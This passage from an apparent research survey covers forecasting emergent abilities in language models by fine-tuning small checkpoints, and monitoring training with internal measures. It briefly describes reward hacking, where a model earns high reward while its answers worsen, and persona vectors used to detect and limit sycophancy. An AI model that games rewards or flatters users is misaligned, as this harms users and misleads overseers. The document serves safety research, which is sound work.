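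Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast abilities on which all current models still perform at the level of chance. Like Du and colleagues, they still saw emergence on multiple-choice questions when they used a continuous score. Their method uses the fact that a weak model can often learn a task from a few hundred examples when it cannot yet do it from a prompt:

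1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data, D, and measure their accuracy.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss E at which accuracy starts to rise. With more data, it starts to rise in weaker models, which have a higher loss.
3. Fit the curve E = k(log D)^α + C to these points, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the pretraining loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

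They tested this on checkpoints of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter models in OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. The four benchmarks covered exam questions, school mathematics, everyday knowledge and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value, and often much closer. In the best cases, models trained with a quarter of the necessary computation were enough for an accurate prediction.

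An error of 0.1 nats can still matter a great deal, because loss falls more slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, for example, reducing it from 2.2 to 2.1 nats would take about 2.5 times as much computation, which is much of the fourfold range over which the method gives warning.

Snell and colleagues measured scale by pretraining loss and found that models of different sizes perform similarly at the same loss. The method could therefore also forecast when an ability will appear within a single run, if the developer can predict the loss curve. It doesn't require a circuit or a second large model, so it avoids two of the obstacles above. But someone has to specify the ability in advance, collect examples of it and train a model to do it. If the ability is dangerous, that means creating a weaker version of it. The tests also used benchmarks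 on which larger open models had already succeeded, so the correct answers were already known. Forecasting an ability that no model has yet would be a harder test.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach, which uses proxy tasks. These are simpler tests on which small models' results correlate with later abilities. The survey also cites a finding that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

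### Current practice

Developers already forecast some abilities of large models from smaller ones. As Hu and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's performance on some tasks from models trained with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation. The company did not disclose its method and acknowledged that certain abilities remained unpredictable.

Barez and colleagues outline a procedure for using internal measures during training, which would take more than a forecast. The developer sets an acceptable range for a quantity in advance, monitors it at each checkpoint, and intervenes if it leaves the range, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. The developer then checks that the unwanted ability has not returned. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system does all of this at scale, though companies may do such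 monitoring without publishing it.

The closest published examples come from training after pretraining. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while its answers get worse for users. They used measurements that don't involve a circuit, such as how far the model has drifted and how varied its output is. Given one case in which reward hacking followed and one in which it did not, their predictor would rank the two correctly 82 per cent of the time.

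Persona vectors are closer to a circuit-based measure. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as sycophancy, and researchers can extract it automatically from a description of the trait. During fine-tuning, movement along the vector correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. Researchers can also project the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning to identify examples that would cause such a change, and steer along it during fine-tuning to limit how strongly the model acquires the trait. Barez and colleagues regard this as a working example of every step of their procedure for fine-tuning. It works partly because the model can already represent the trait when monitoring begins, and researchers cannot extract such a direction for an ability that the model has not yet developed in pretraining.
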